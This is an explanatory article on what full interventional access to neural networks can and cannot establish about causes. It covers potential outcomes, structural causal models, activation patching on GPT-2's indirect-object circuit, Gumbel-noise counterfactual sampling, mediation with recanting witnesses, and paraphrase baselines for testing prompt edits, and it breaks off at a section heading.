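# Full interventional access to AI models: what it can and cannot establish about causes

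## Causal questions, and what it means to have full access to a model

Causal inference is the study of how to find out, from data and experiments, what affects what. Statisticians, economists and medical researchers developed most of its methods for things they could act on at most once, such as a patient, a school year or an economy. But anyone who has a trained neural network's weights (the numbers set by training) can run the network as often as they like, choose its inputs, fix the random draws that determine its words, and read or overwrite any value it computes between input and output. Full interventional access means having all of these abilities. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, depends on it.

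Full access to a model is relevant to three questions that are easy to confuse: what a particular intervention did to the output, how the model works when nobody intervenes, and why training produced a model that works that way. Suppose a researcher deletes one component and the model starts naming the wrong capital cities. The researcher has then answered the first question for those prompts. The result is evidence on the second question but not proof, since the deletion may have broken something that has little to do with how the model normally finds capitals. It has almost no bearing on the third question.

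### Confounding and the missing comparison

Suppose a school offers a new arithmetic programme and lets parents sign their children up. At the end of the year, the enrolled children score ten points higher on a test than the others. The programme may have caused the gap. But attentive parents are more likely both to enrol their children and to help with homework, so the gap could appear even if the programme had no effect. This problem is called confounding, where a common cause (parental attention) makes two things (enrolment and scores) vary together even if neither affects the other.

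In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) used a similar classroom to explain why causal effects are hard to measure. Each child u has two potential scores. Y(u, t) is the score the child would get after a year in the new programme, and Y(u, c) is the score the same child would get after a year of ordinary lessons. The effect of the programme on this child is the difference, Y(u, t) − Y(u, c). Nobody can observe this difference, because the child cannot spend the same year in both. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

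He described two ways around it. One, which he called the scientific solution, is to assume that things stay the same between trials. To learn what a light switch does, a person looks at the lamp, flicks the switch and looks again. This inference assumes that the lamp's response does not depend on when the trial happens and that the first trial does not affect the second. Both assumptions are plausible for a switch but unrealistic for a child, who cannot unlearn a year of arithmetic. They can be wrong even for the switch. If the lamp has been going on and off by itself all evening, one flick is weak evidence. A program that anyone can restart from the same state is far more like the switch than the child, which is why networks can seem the easy case for causal inference.

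The statistical solution gives up on the single child and aims at an average over many, T = E[Y(t)] − E[Y(c)], where E stands for the average over all the children. The school's records do not supply T directly. They supply the average score of the enrolled children minus the average score of the rest. If the programme adds the same amount T to every child's score, Holland's algebra gives

observed gap = T + { E[Y(c) | enrolled] − E[Y(c) | not enrolled] }.

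The part in braces is the contribution of confounding, the gap that would have existed between the two groups had everyone stayed in ordinary lessons. Attentive parents make it positive. If a coin decides who enrols, the coin is independent of the parents' attention and of everything else about the children, including whatever nobody thought to measure. In a large enough school, the part in braces then shrinks to roughly zero and the observed gap estimates T. But randomisation only gives an average. Holland pointed out that if the effect varies a lot from child to child, the average may be irrelevant to a particular child, however carefully we estimate it.

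### Identification is not estimation

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to measure, which in the school example is T. Estimation means approximating the estimand from limited data, and more data improves the approximation. Identification comes before estimation and means showing that the available evidence and stated assumptions allow only one answer to the causal question.

When enrolment is voluntary, a ten-point gap between enrolled children and the rest could arise because the programme raised scores by ten points and the groups were otherwise alike, or because the programme did nothing and the groups already differed by ten points. Testing a million more children would measure the gap more precisely, but it would not help us tell which explanation is right.

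Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state their claims in these terms. They use "equivalence class" to mean a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish, and they stress that the class depends on what the investigator can do. In their example, looking at, weighing and picking up two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, reveals no difference however often one repeats it, but a magnet reveals the difference at once.

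### Structural models and Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave causal questions a formal language. Its basic object, the structural causal model, has three ingredients: variables whose values come from outside, with a probability distribution over them; variables inside the model; and, for each inside variable, a function that computes it from the others. The school would look like this:

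- enrolment = f(parental attention, chance)
- score = g(enrolment, parental attention, chance)

An intervention, which Pearl writes do(enrolment = t), replaces the function f with the constant t and leaves every other function unchanged. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this removes the arrow from parental attention to enrolment. So the scores of children who happened to enrol, P(score | enrolment = t), and the scores that would follow if the school enrolled everyone, P(score | do(enrolment = t)), are different quantities. Assigning enrolment by coin toss is a physical way to perform the do-operation.

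Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Association concerns which things tend to occur together. Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes something. A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened in a single past case if something had been different, such as whether a particular child would have scored higher that year in the other programme. Answering it requires holding all the outside variables, including chance, at the values they took for that child and changing only the enrolment.

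Joshi and colleagues give the example of language models, which often refuse harmful requests. In an associational study, researchers check whether certain internal values predict refusal. In an interventional study, they overwrite those values and count how often the model then refuses. The counterfactual question is what internal change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered. Evidence from one level does not generally settle a question on the next. Internal values might predict refusal perfectly without causing it if an earlier stage of the computation affects both, just as parental attention affects both enrolment and scores.

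### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At a given token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and brings in information mainly from those with high weights. Researchers say the head "attends to" these tokens. The MLP works on each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons.

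Heads and MLPs do not pass their results straight to one another. Each reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. If z(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) the summed output of that layer's heads and m(l) the output of its MLP, then

z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l).

A head in layer 2 can therefore affect a head in layer 9 directly, and information can flow around any single component. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, from which the program draws the next token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3 makes the first token about twenty times as probable as the second.

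All this fits Pearl's scheme closely. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) spell out the match in *The Hydra Effect*. The input is the outside variables, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes) and the logits are the inside variables, and the program itself supplies the functions. Overwriting an activation and letting the rest of the model run is literally a do-operation. McGrath and colleagues add that this does not mean the network has learned a causal model of the world, or that it reasons causally.

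The most common experiment of this kind is activation patching, which overwrites an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. First, the model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. Next, it processes a corrupted prompt that names the Colosseum instead. Finally, it processes the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation restored from the clean run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component matters for the answer. Researchers can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, which can give different results.

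Ablation overwrites an activation to delete the information it carries. The replacement may be zero, an average or a value from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task.

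Components are not always the most convenient units. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps capitalised words and the names of animals. Many researchers therefore study directions instead. A direction is a line in the space of activation vectors, a weighted mixture of many neurons, which they take to represent a concept. To find many directions at once, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers can list a network's heads and neurons directly, but they have to find most directions with an additional procedure that brings its own assumptions.

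### Four grades of access

Someone using a public chatbot can control only the prompts. This is enough to run experiments, including randomised ones, on how inputs affect outputs, but it can leave the inside of the model completely undetermined. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents two small networks of noisy units, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way at a fixed delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the networks, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

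The next grade adds control of sampling. A language model samples its words at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If the reply changes after a researcher edits the prompt, chance may have caused the change. A researcher who can set the random numbers can use the same ones before and after the edit, so that only the prompt differs. This control matters most for counterfactual questions about a single reply.

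A researcher who can also read and overwrite the model's weights and activations has full interventional access. Developers have it for their own models, and anyone with enough hardware has it for models whose weights are public. Overwriting can answer questions that reading cannot. In another network that He and colleagues analysed, two units were hidden, and recordings of the remaining units depended only on the product of the hidden units' reliabilities. Networks with the same product therefore looked identical, however long the recordings were. A single intervention, setting one hidden unit to a chosen value, was enough to distinguish them.

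The highest grade of access includes the training pipeline, meaning the data, code and computing power needed to train the model again with something changed. Full interventional access does not include this. Someone with only the finished weights can establish that a mechanism exists and what happens without it, but cannot rerun the training that produced it.

### The test case: indirect object identification

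Most arguments about these methods eventually return to one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its probability averaged only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words. That may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for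 the same model.

Researchers corrupt prompts in several ways. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which keeps the sentence natural and changes the right answer to "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie bought flowers for", which keeps the grammar but leaves no single right answer.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit made up of 26 of them. They worked backwards from the logits, looking at each step for heads that directly affected the ones they had already found, and sorted the 26 heads into seven classes.

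| Class of head | Number | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
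| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over most of the copying when the name movers are disabled |

The model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. The evidence for these steps is uneven. It is good for the name movers, which place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. In a test of what they write to the output, the name they read was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, Wang and colleagues listed further checks that they did not have time to run.

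Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. When they replaced every head outside it with its average over the three-name prompts, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the full model's performance, a measure known as faithfulness. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both got worse to the same degree. The declines were roughly equal for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original score. The circuit also includes only attention heads. The MLPs were left running throughout, and the model could not do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

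A simple change to the prompt shows another gap in the three-step description. If a sentence like "Mary had a good day" comes before the final clause, both names occur twice, and a model that strictly discarded every repeated name would have no name left to output. GPT-2 small does get worse on such prompts, ranking the wrong name higher in 23% of them, compared with under 1% normally. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition. But the model still ranks the right name higher in the other 77%, so the description cannot be complete.

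GPT-2 small is tiny beside today's models, and its circuit is a historical test case, useful because so many people have examined it with different methods. In November 2026, He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the last token. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a run on a different prompt, then counted how often the model gave that other prompt's answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass 90%. Five other models of the same architecture, trained the same way from different random starting points, needed two each, although all six did the task with at least 98.9% accuracy. The three heads do not contradict the 26 that Wang and colleagues found, because that earlier work looked for everything that contributes to the task, from the first detection of a repeated name to the final output. The size of "the circuit" depends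 on the criterion, and can differ under the same criterion between models that perform the task equally well.

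## Causal problems that full access removes

### The network as a known causal model

In most sciences, a structural causal model is a hypothesis. A researcher who writes score = g(enrolment, parental attention, chance) does not know the function g, and has probably left out causes that matter, such as sleep or a gifted teacher. Someone who holds a trained network already has the equations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as

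H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. Nothing inside the network is random, so the input and the intervention together fix every activation and the output. A large transformer has many more equations, but they have the same form.

Full interventional access lets a researcher calculate the effect of any activation on any later one. To find out how a neuron in layer 3 affects an attention head in layer 9 on a given prompt, the researcher runs the prompt twice, setting the neuron to a different value each time, and compares the head's outputs. This requires no assumptions about the head's other causes, since they either stay the same across the two runs or change because the neuron did.

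Full access removes several of the classroom's problems. Researchers can make the comparison Holland said was missing by rerunning the program from the same starting point under the other condition. His two assumptions about the light switch hold by construction for a network whose weights stay frozen. No common cause inside the model is hidden, because researchers can read every internal value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure or manipulate so precisely. One minor practical exception is that reruns may not match exactly, because parallel hardware sometimes adds numbers in a different order and the rounding differences can decide between two nearly tied tokens.

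The effect on one prompt is exact, but the average effect over a population of prompts still has to be estimated from a sample. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound that Asiaee uses requires n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs to get within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that means about 18,400 runs to get within 0.01 and about 740 to get within 0.05. Asiaee also warns that researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which ordinary confidence intervals don't account for. Full access makes the extra runs easy, but researchers still have to do them and say which prompts they represent.

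### A network with two copies of its input

Consider a network with an input X that is either 0 or 1, two internal units and an output:

A = X, B = X, Y = A.

A, B and Y all equal X on every run. Suppose an observer records all of them but does not know the rule for Y. Four rules fit the records equally well.

| Rule for Y | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
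| Y = A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = 1 if either is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network only reaches the states A = B = 0 and A = B = 1. All four rules agree on those states, so recording more runs would not distinguish between them. B predicts Y perfectly, but only because X causes both, which is confounding.

The researcher sets B by hand. With the input at 1 and B forced to 0, the output stays at 1, which eliminates the second and third rules. With the input at 0 and B forced to 1, the output stays at 0, which eliminates the fourth. These two runs show that B has no effect on Y. The researcher can break the link between X and B directly and has only one network to learn about, whereas the school needed a coin toss and many children to break such a link.

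The state that did most to distinguish the rival rules, A = 1 and B = 0, never occurs naturally. Only an unnatural state could distinguish them, because they agree on all the natural ones. Using such a state is harmless in this network, since the rule Y = A is equally well defined in every state, but in a large model such states can trigger computation that natural inputs never would.

Someone with the weights could also skip the experiment and see that A has a weight of 1 in the equation for Y and B has a weight of 0. That works for four variables, but in GPT-2 small an early head can influence the output through a great many later heads and MLPs, so running the intervention is the practical way to find out what the equations imply.

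### What would have happened on a particular run

Full access also lets researchers answer counterfactual questions about a single case, the third of Pearl's levels. Pearl answers such questions in three steps: infer the outside variables from what happened (abduction), make the change (action), and compute what follows with the outside variables held fixed (prediction). The first step is impossible for a child's test score, because nobody can recover everything that affected it. With a network, the outside variable is the prompt, which the researcher already has. The researcher can then carry out the other two steps by rerunning the same prompt through the same weights with one change.

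Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, notes that everyone accepts a simple rerun as the counterfactual when the program always outputs the token with the highest logit, a setting known as temperature zero. The dispute is about text that the program samples at random, and it concerns only which token is drawn, because the effect of a change on the logits is still exact.

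Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty with a model that gives its favourite colour as blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. To see what it would have added had it said purple, one can replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue. It might then thank the user for asking. But this comparison changes the random draw as well as the colour, and with a different draw the model might have thanked the user after "blue" too.

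### Holding the noise fixed

To change only the colour, the researcher has to separate the chance in sampling from everything else. Chatzi and colleagues do this with a method called the Gumbel-max trick, as do Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, who worked independently. At each step, the program draws a separate random number U(v) for every token v in the vocabulary and outputs

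the token v with the largest value of logit(v) + U(v).

Each U(v) comes from the Gumbel distribution, which one can sample by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). With this noise, each token is selected with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is in the U's, so the researcher can record them, make an edit and rerun the model with the same values.

A two-token example from Chatzi and colleagues shows why the replay matters. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the draw produces A. An edit then raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3. If the researcher reruns the edited version with fresh noise, B comes out 30% of the time, and each of those reruns makes it look as though the edit switched the answer to B, even though it made B less likely. If the researcher reuses the original noise, A always comes out again, because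 it was already ahead and the edit increased its lead. If the original draw had been B, the replay would switch to A a quarter of the time, because the edit removed a quarter of B's probability.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token, so that a continuation that begins halfway through a reply can use the same random numbers as the original reply did from that point. Restarting the program with the same random seed would instead give the continuation the numbers used for the reply's beginning.

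Researchers should not share random noise between unrelated prompts, because doing so introduces a confounder. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, repeatedly gave language models multiple-choice tests. When every question in a pass used the same seed, a random draw that favoured the letter B favoured it in every question the model answered at the same step, so questions came out right or wrong together. This pattern could easily be mistaken for a shared gap in the model's knowledge. It did not appear in twelve sets of runs that used a separate seed for each answer.

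When a text already exists and nobody recorded the noise used to generate it, the text only narrows down what that noise could have been. Ravfogel and colleagues sample from the values consistent with the text. They used this method to check an edit to the weights of GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, that was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris and generated the versions that the edited model would have written with the same noise. Only 54.6% of these placed the museum in Rome. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from "Bernard le Gendre" to a Pope Hadrian. With fresh noise, such differences would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between samples.

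### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

A model can sample words using Gumbel noise or other methods, and different methods can lead to different conclusions about what would have happened after an edit. Suppose the next word is blue with probability 0.5, green with 0.25 and red with 0.25, and the model outputs "green". If an edit had changed the probabilities to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, whether the word would still have been green depends on the sampling method.

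Another common sampler lays the words end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point. If the order is blue, green, red, then green covers 0.5 to 0.75 before the edit and red covers 0.5 to 1 after it, so any point that gave green now gives red. If the order is green, blue, red, then green covers 0 to 0.25 both times, so any point that gave green still does.

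| Sampler | Word stays green | Word becomes red |
|---|---|---|
| Line ordered blue, green, red | 0% | 100% |
| Line ordered green, blue, red | 100% | 0% |
| Gumbel noise | 80% | 20% |

The three samplers produce each word as often as one another, both before and after the edit, so counting outputs cannot reveal which one is in use, however many experiments one runs. Ravfogel and colleagues treat this as an example of a general fact, that two causal models can predict the same outcome frequencies for every intervention and still differ on individual cases.

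They prefer Gumbel noise partly because it has counterfactual stability, meaning that the outcome switches to another token only if the edit raised that token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. They also prove that, with more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise gives this property to a sampler that adds independent noise from a single distribution to every logit and picks the largest total. But they acknowledge that using this form of sampler is a choice, which they justify mainly by its long use in the study of human decisions, and that other stable samplers exist.

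Beckers thinks the construction answers a narrower question than it appears to. On his view, a language model is a source of probabilities, and the counterfactual to a sampled reply is whatever the model might produce for the other prompt, with its normal probabilities, regardless of what it said the first time. Replaying the noise adds a preference for replies close to the original. That preference is useful for some purposes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that uses it to rewrite a piece of student work to a different target score while keeping it similar to the original. The preference is unhelpful for finding small changes to a prompt that make a big difference to the reply, because it hides some of the differences.

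If the researcher controls the sampler, much of this disagreement is about which question to ask. The sampler is code, so the researcher can look up which one is in use, and once its random numbers are recorded, the program's alternative reply is fixed. But that reply depends on both the model and the sampler, so two companies that ran the same weights with different samplers could get different answers about the same sentence. A claim about the model alone is safer when stated in terms of probabilities.

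Full access to a model also doesn't extend to its environment. When a model acts as an agent, sending commands and reading the results, the environment has its own randomness. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) treats the agent and its environment as one causal model and relies on a simulation of the environment to supply the results that would have come back, so the accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

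### Nested counterfactuals and the recanting witness

Some causal questions combine two situations that cannot both happen. Suppose the arithmetic programme raises scores partly by getting children to do more homework. To separate the effect of homework from the programme's other effects, one might ask what a child would score in the programme if they did as much homework as they would have done in ordinary lessons. In symbols this is Y(t, M(c)), where M is homework, t the programme and c ordinary lessons. The general form is Y(a, M(a')), the output under input a with M set to the value it would have under a'.

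No experiment on children measures this directly. A school could fix enrolled children's homework at two hours, but it cannot fix it at the amount each child would have done under ordinary lessons, because nobody observes that amount. Researchers therefore rely on a cross-world assumption, which *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) states as independence between variables in different counterfactual worlds. Here, the amount of homework a child would do under ordinary lessons must be independent of the score that child would get in the programme with a given amount of homework, after accounting for measured differences between children. No data can test this assumption, because no child is ever both in the programme and in ordinary lessons.

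Sometimes even that assumption is not enough. Suppose the programme also raises children's confidence, Z, which leads them to do more homework and also helps them directly in the test. How much of the programme's effect runs from confidence through homework to the score? Answering this requires a child who is confident when doing homework and not confident when sitting the test. Confidence is then a recanting witness, a variable that has to take one value for one path and a different value for another. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains a theorem of Avin, Shpitser and Pearl: if there are no hidden variables, the effect along a chosen set of paths is identifiable exactly when no recanting witness is present. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) writes out the five nested quantities needed to separate all the paths in a case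 like this one. Four are identifiable under the standard assumptions. The exception is

Y(a', Z(a'), M(a, Z(a))),

in which Z takes its a' value where it affects Y directly and its a value where it affects M.

In a network, this is ordinary activation patching: M is copied from a run on input a into a run on input a'. The more complicated quantity Y(a', Z(a'), M(a, Z(a'))) takes three runs. The first runs on a' and stores Z, the second runs on a with that Z in place and stores M, and the third runs on a' with that M in place. Neither procedure needs an independence assumption.

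*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) helps to explain why networks are much easier. It shows that, without a recanting witness, these cross-world quantities match ordinary interventions in an enlarged diagram that splits the treatment into a separate part for each outgoing arrow. A school can occasionally do something similar, perhaps by handing out the programme's homework sheets without its lessons. In a network, a researcher can do this for any arrow, because the program can pass different values of the same activation to different later components.

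This ability is especially important for studying transformers. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component, since it carries earlier information both into the component and around it. Full access still gives the exact value of Y(a, M(a')). However, the resulting difference in output is not necessarily the component's own contribution, because it can also depend on what the rest of the model is doing.

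### Are counterfactual claims unverifiable?

Joshi and colleagues are much less optimistic, arguing in February 2026 that counterfactual claims about a model's output "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In their example, a model has answered the Eiffel Tower prompt with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if its layer-5 activations had come from the Colosseum prompt. They say patching carries out only the middle step of Pearl's recipe, which is making the change. It lacks the structural model needed for the other two steps, inferring the outside factors and predicting the result with those factors held fixed.

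This objection does not apply to activations. The outside factors are the prompt and any sampling noise, both of which the researcher can record, and the structural model is the program itself. The Eiffel Tower question can be answered without an experiment. In the notation that Joshi and colleagues use, each layer depends only on the layer before it. If all of layer 5 is set to its Colosseum values, every later layer will also take its Colosseum values, and the model will produce the same output as it does for the Colosseum. The effect of patching a single head cannot be deduced this way, but a researcher can measure it for a given prompt with one run.

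A counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed. "The answer would have been different without this attention head" could describe a case where later heads respond to the loss, or one where they keep their original values. The two cases may give different answers, and a researcher with full access can compute both.

The objection is much stronger for human concepts. To test whether a model would have refused a request if it had represented the request as harmful, a researcher must know which change to the activations amounts to representing harm. The researcher might use the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts as a direction. But if the harmful prompts were also ruder, the direction may represent rudeness as well, and adding it would test a different claim. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about honesty and formality, which are indistinguishable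 in any set of examples where they always occur together. Each candidate direction gives an exact, repeatable answer, but the answers can conflict, and the weights contain no label identifying which direction is the concept.

Concepts also cause problems in the output. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a text adventure in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They then ask what the model would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Replaying the sampling noise favours the token "2", so a cautious choice counts as evidence for a reckless one. They instead classify the original action as cautious and carry the caution over to the new scene. This gives a more sensible answer, but somebody has to decide that caution is the relevant category.

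Joshi and colleagues also had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. Their typical examples are the word "encodes" and the phrase "the circuit". The main problem is that "encodes" implies a meaning and "the circuit" implies that there are no alternatives, and rerunning a single prompt cannot establish either. That the claims are counterfactual is a smaller problem.

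### Causal facts and understanding

Geiger and colleagues observe that, in an obvious sense, we already know "all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model". The model's weights and the arithmetic that combines them account for every output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare someone with this knowledge to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body but might still be unable to say how the body works.

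For the two-copy network, the full list of causal facts is short enough to serve as an explanation. For GPT-2 small, the list contains about 124 million weights. A researcher could use it to predict correctly that the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but nothing in it refers to names or repetition. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for a simpler causal model, with variables that people can understand, whose behaviour under intervention matches the network's. Full access lets a researcher test such a model thoroughly, but the researcher has to propose the variables first.

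## Rerunning a model with changed prompts or changed reasoning

The easiest variables to propose are the ones already written in the prompt. A researcher who wants to know whether a patient's gender affects a model's diagnosis can replace "man" with "woman" and run the model again. The researcher knows exactly which tokens changed and, if the sampling noise stays the same, any difference in the reply is an effect of the edit. It's harder to say whether the difference is an effect of gender, because gender is a concept and the edit only replaces words.

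### One edit, several changes

Suppose a prompt begins "A 45-year-old man comes to the clinic with his wife". Changing "man" to "woman" and "his" to "her" changes the patient's gender but also makes the marriage same-sex. Changing "wife" to "husband" as well keeps the marriage opposite-sex but changes the spouse's gender too. Adding the line "Patient gender: female" makes the prompt longer and draws attention to gender. All of these are reasonable ways to make the patient a woman, and a model may respond differently to each.

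The school example has the same difficulty. An experienced teacher might teach the new arithmetic programme in the morning, or a trainee might teach it on Friday afternoons. If a child would get the same score either way, "the effect of the programme" on that child has one meaning. Epidemiologists call the assumption that all versions of a treatment lead to the same outcome "treatment variation irrelevance". If it is false, a claim about the effect is ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

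Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that the assumption fails for edited prompts because a variable can reach a language model only through particular wording. Every edit is therefore a compound treatment that combines the factor of interest with the words, length and syntax that express it.

Unlike confounding, this problem remains even if the prompts to edit are chosen at random, because every edited prompt still receives the new gender and the new wording together. Running the model more times would not help either.

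### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, or about 137. Rewording one sentence without changing the gender changed the answer in 14.1% of cases, or about 130. The gender edits did change those 137 answers, but they are weak evidence that the model is sensitive to gender in particular, because edits meant to change nothing changed its answers almost as often.

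They propose using paraphrases as a routine baseline, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. For each prompt, they measure the fraction of tokens changed by the edit of interest, then ask a language model to reword the original prompt, changing about the same fraction while keeping its meaning. The fractions need to match because larger paraphrases flip more answers. On a question about whether a patient could manage at home, rewording 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of a small Llama model's answers, and rewording 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the swap's effect, and comparing a long edit with a light paraphrase would overstate the edit's effect.

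With this baseline, Yang and colleagues repeated part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had reported that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed references to it, added hesitant phrases, or added exclamations and words like "really". Combining the four edits, three questions, two models and five ways of measuring a difference gave 120 tests, so they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. Only five tests were significant, all for the edit that added exclamations, on the smaller model and for two of the questions. Neither gender edit had an effect that they could distinguish from that of paraphrasing.

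Yang and colleagues needed the paraphrase baseline as well as a control for sampling randomness. When they compared the edits with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than sampling noise would produce, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Replaying the Gumbel noise ensures that a difference comes from the edit, but it doesn't show which part of the edit caused the difference.

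They also tested an edit that should have a large effect, to check that the baseline didn't make every effect disappear. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answer flipped in 87% of cases and the larger model's in 96%, far above the baseline.

A smaller effect also remained when they asked two Qwen models whether the subjects of 4,472 short biographies were professors or nurses. For the larger model, making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. This almost never changed the answer, because the model usually favoured one profession by far more than that. The gender swap changed answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The bias was clear only because they measured the direction of each shift as well as how often the answer changed.

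The direction of the flips also matters for the MedQA result. Suppose every flip after a change from male to female moved an answer from "refer to a specialist" to "send home", while paraphrases flipped equal numbers of answers each way. The two flip rates could then be identical even though gender had a consistent and worrying effect. The similar rates of 14.9% and 14.1% show that flips alone are poor evidence of sensitivity to gender, but they do not rule out a bias.

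The baseline has other limits. A paraphrase of a medical case can accidentally change how severe or credible the symptoms sound, which makes a real effect of gender harder to detect. Even if the paraphrase changes as many tokens as the edit of interest, those tokens may matter less, since the edit may alter the subject of every sentence while the paraphrase alters a few adjectives. Small samples can also hide real effects. In another test, Yang and colleagues found raw differences of up to 1.0 in log-odds between demographic groups, twice the shift in the biographies, but none was significant against the baseline. That test had only 70 scenarios, which is probably part of the reason. Even a significant result measures only the average effect of the particular wordings tested. An effect of gender separate from all wording may not exist for a system whose only input is text.

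### Trying several edits

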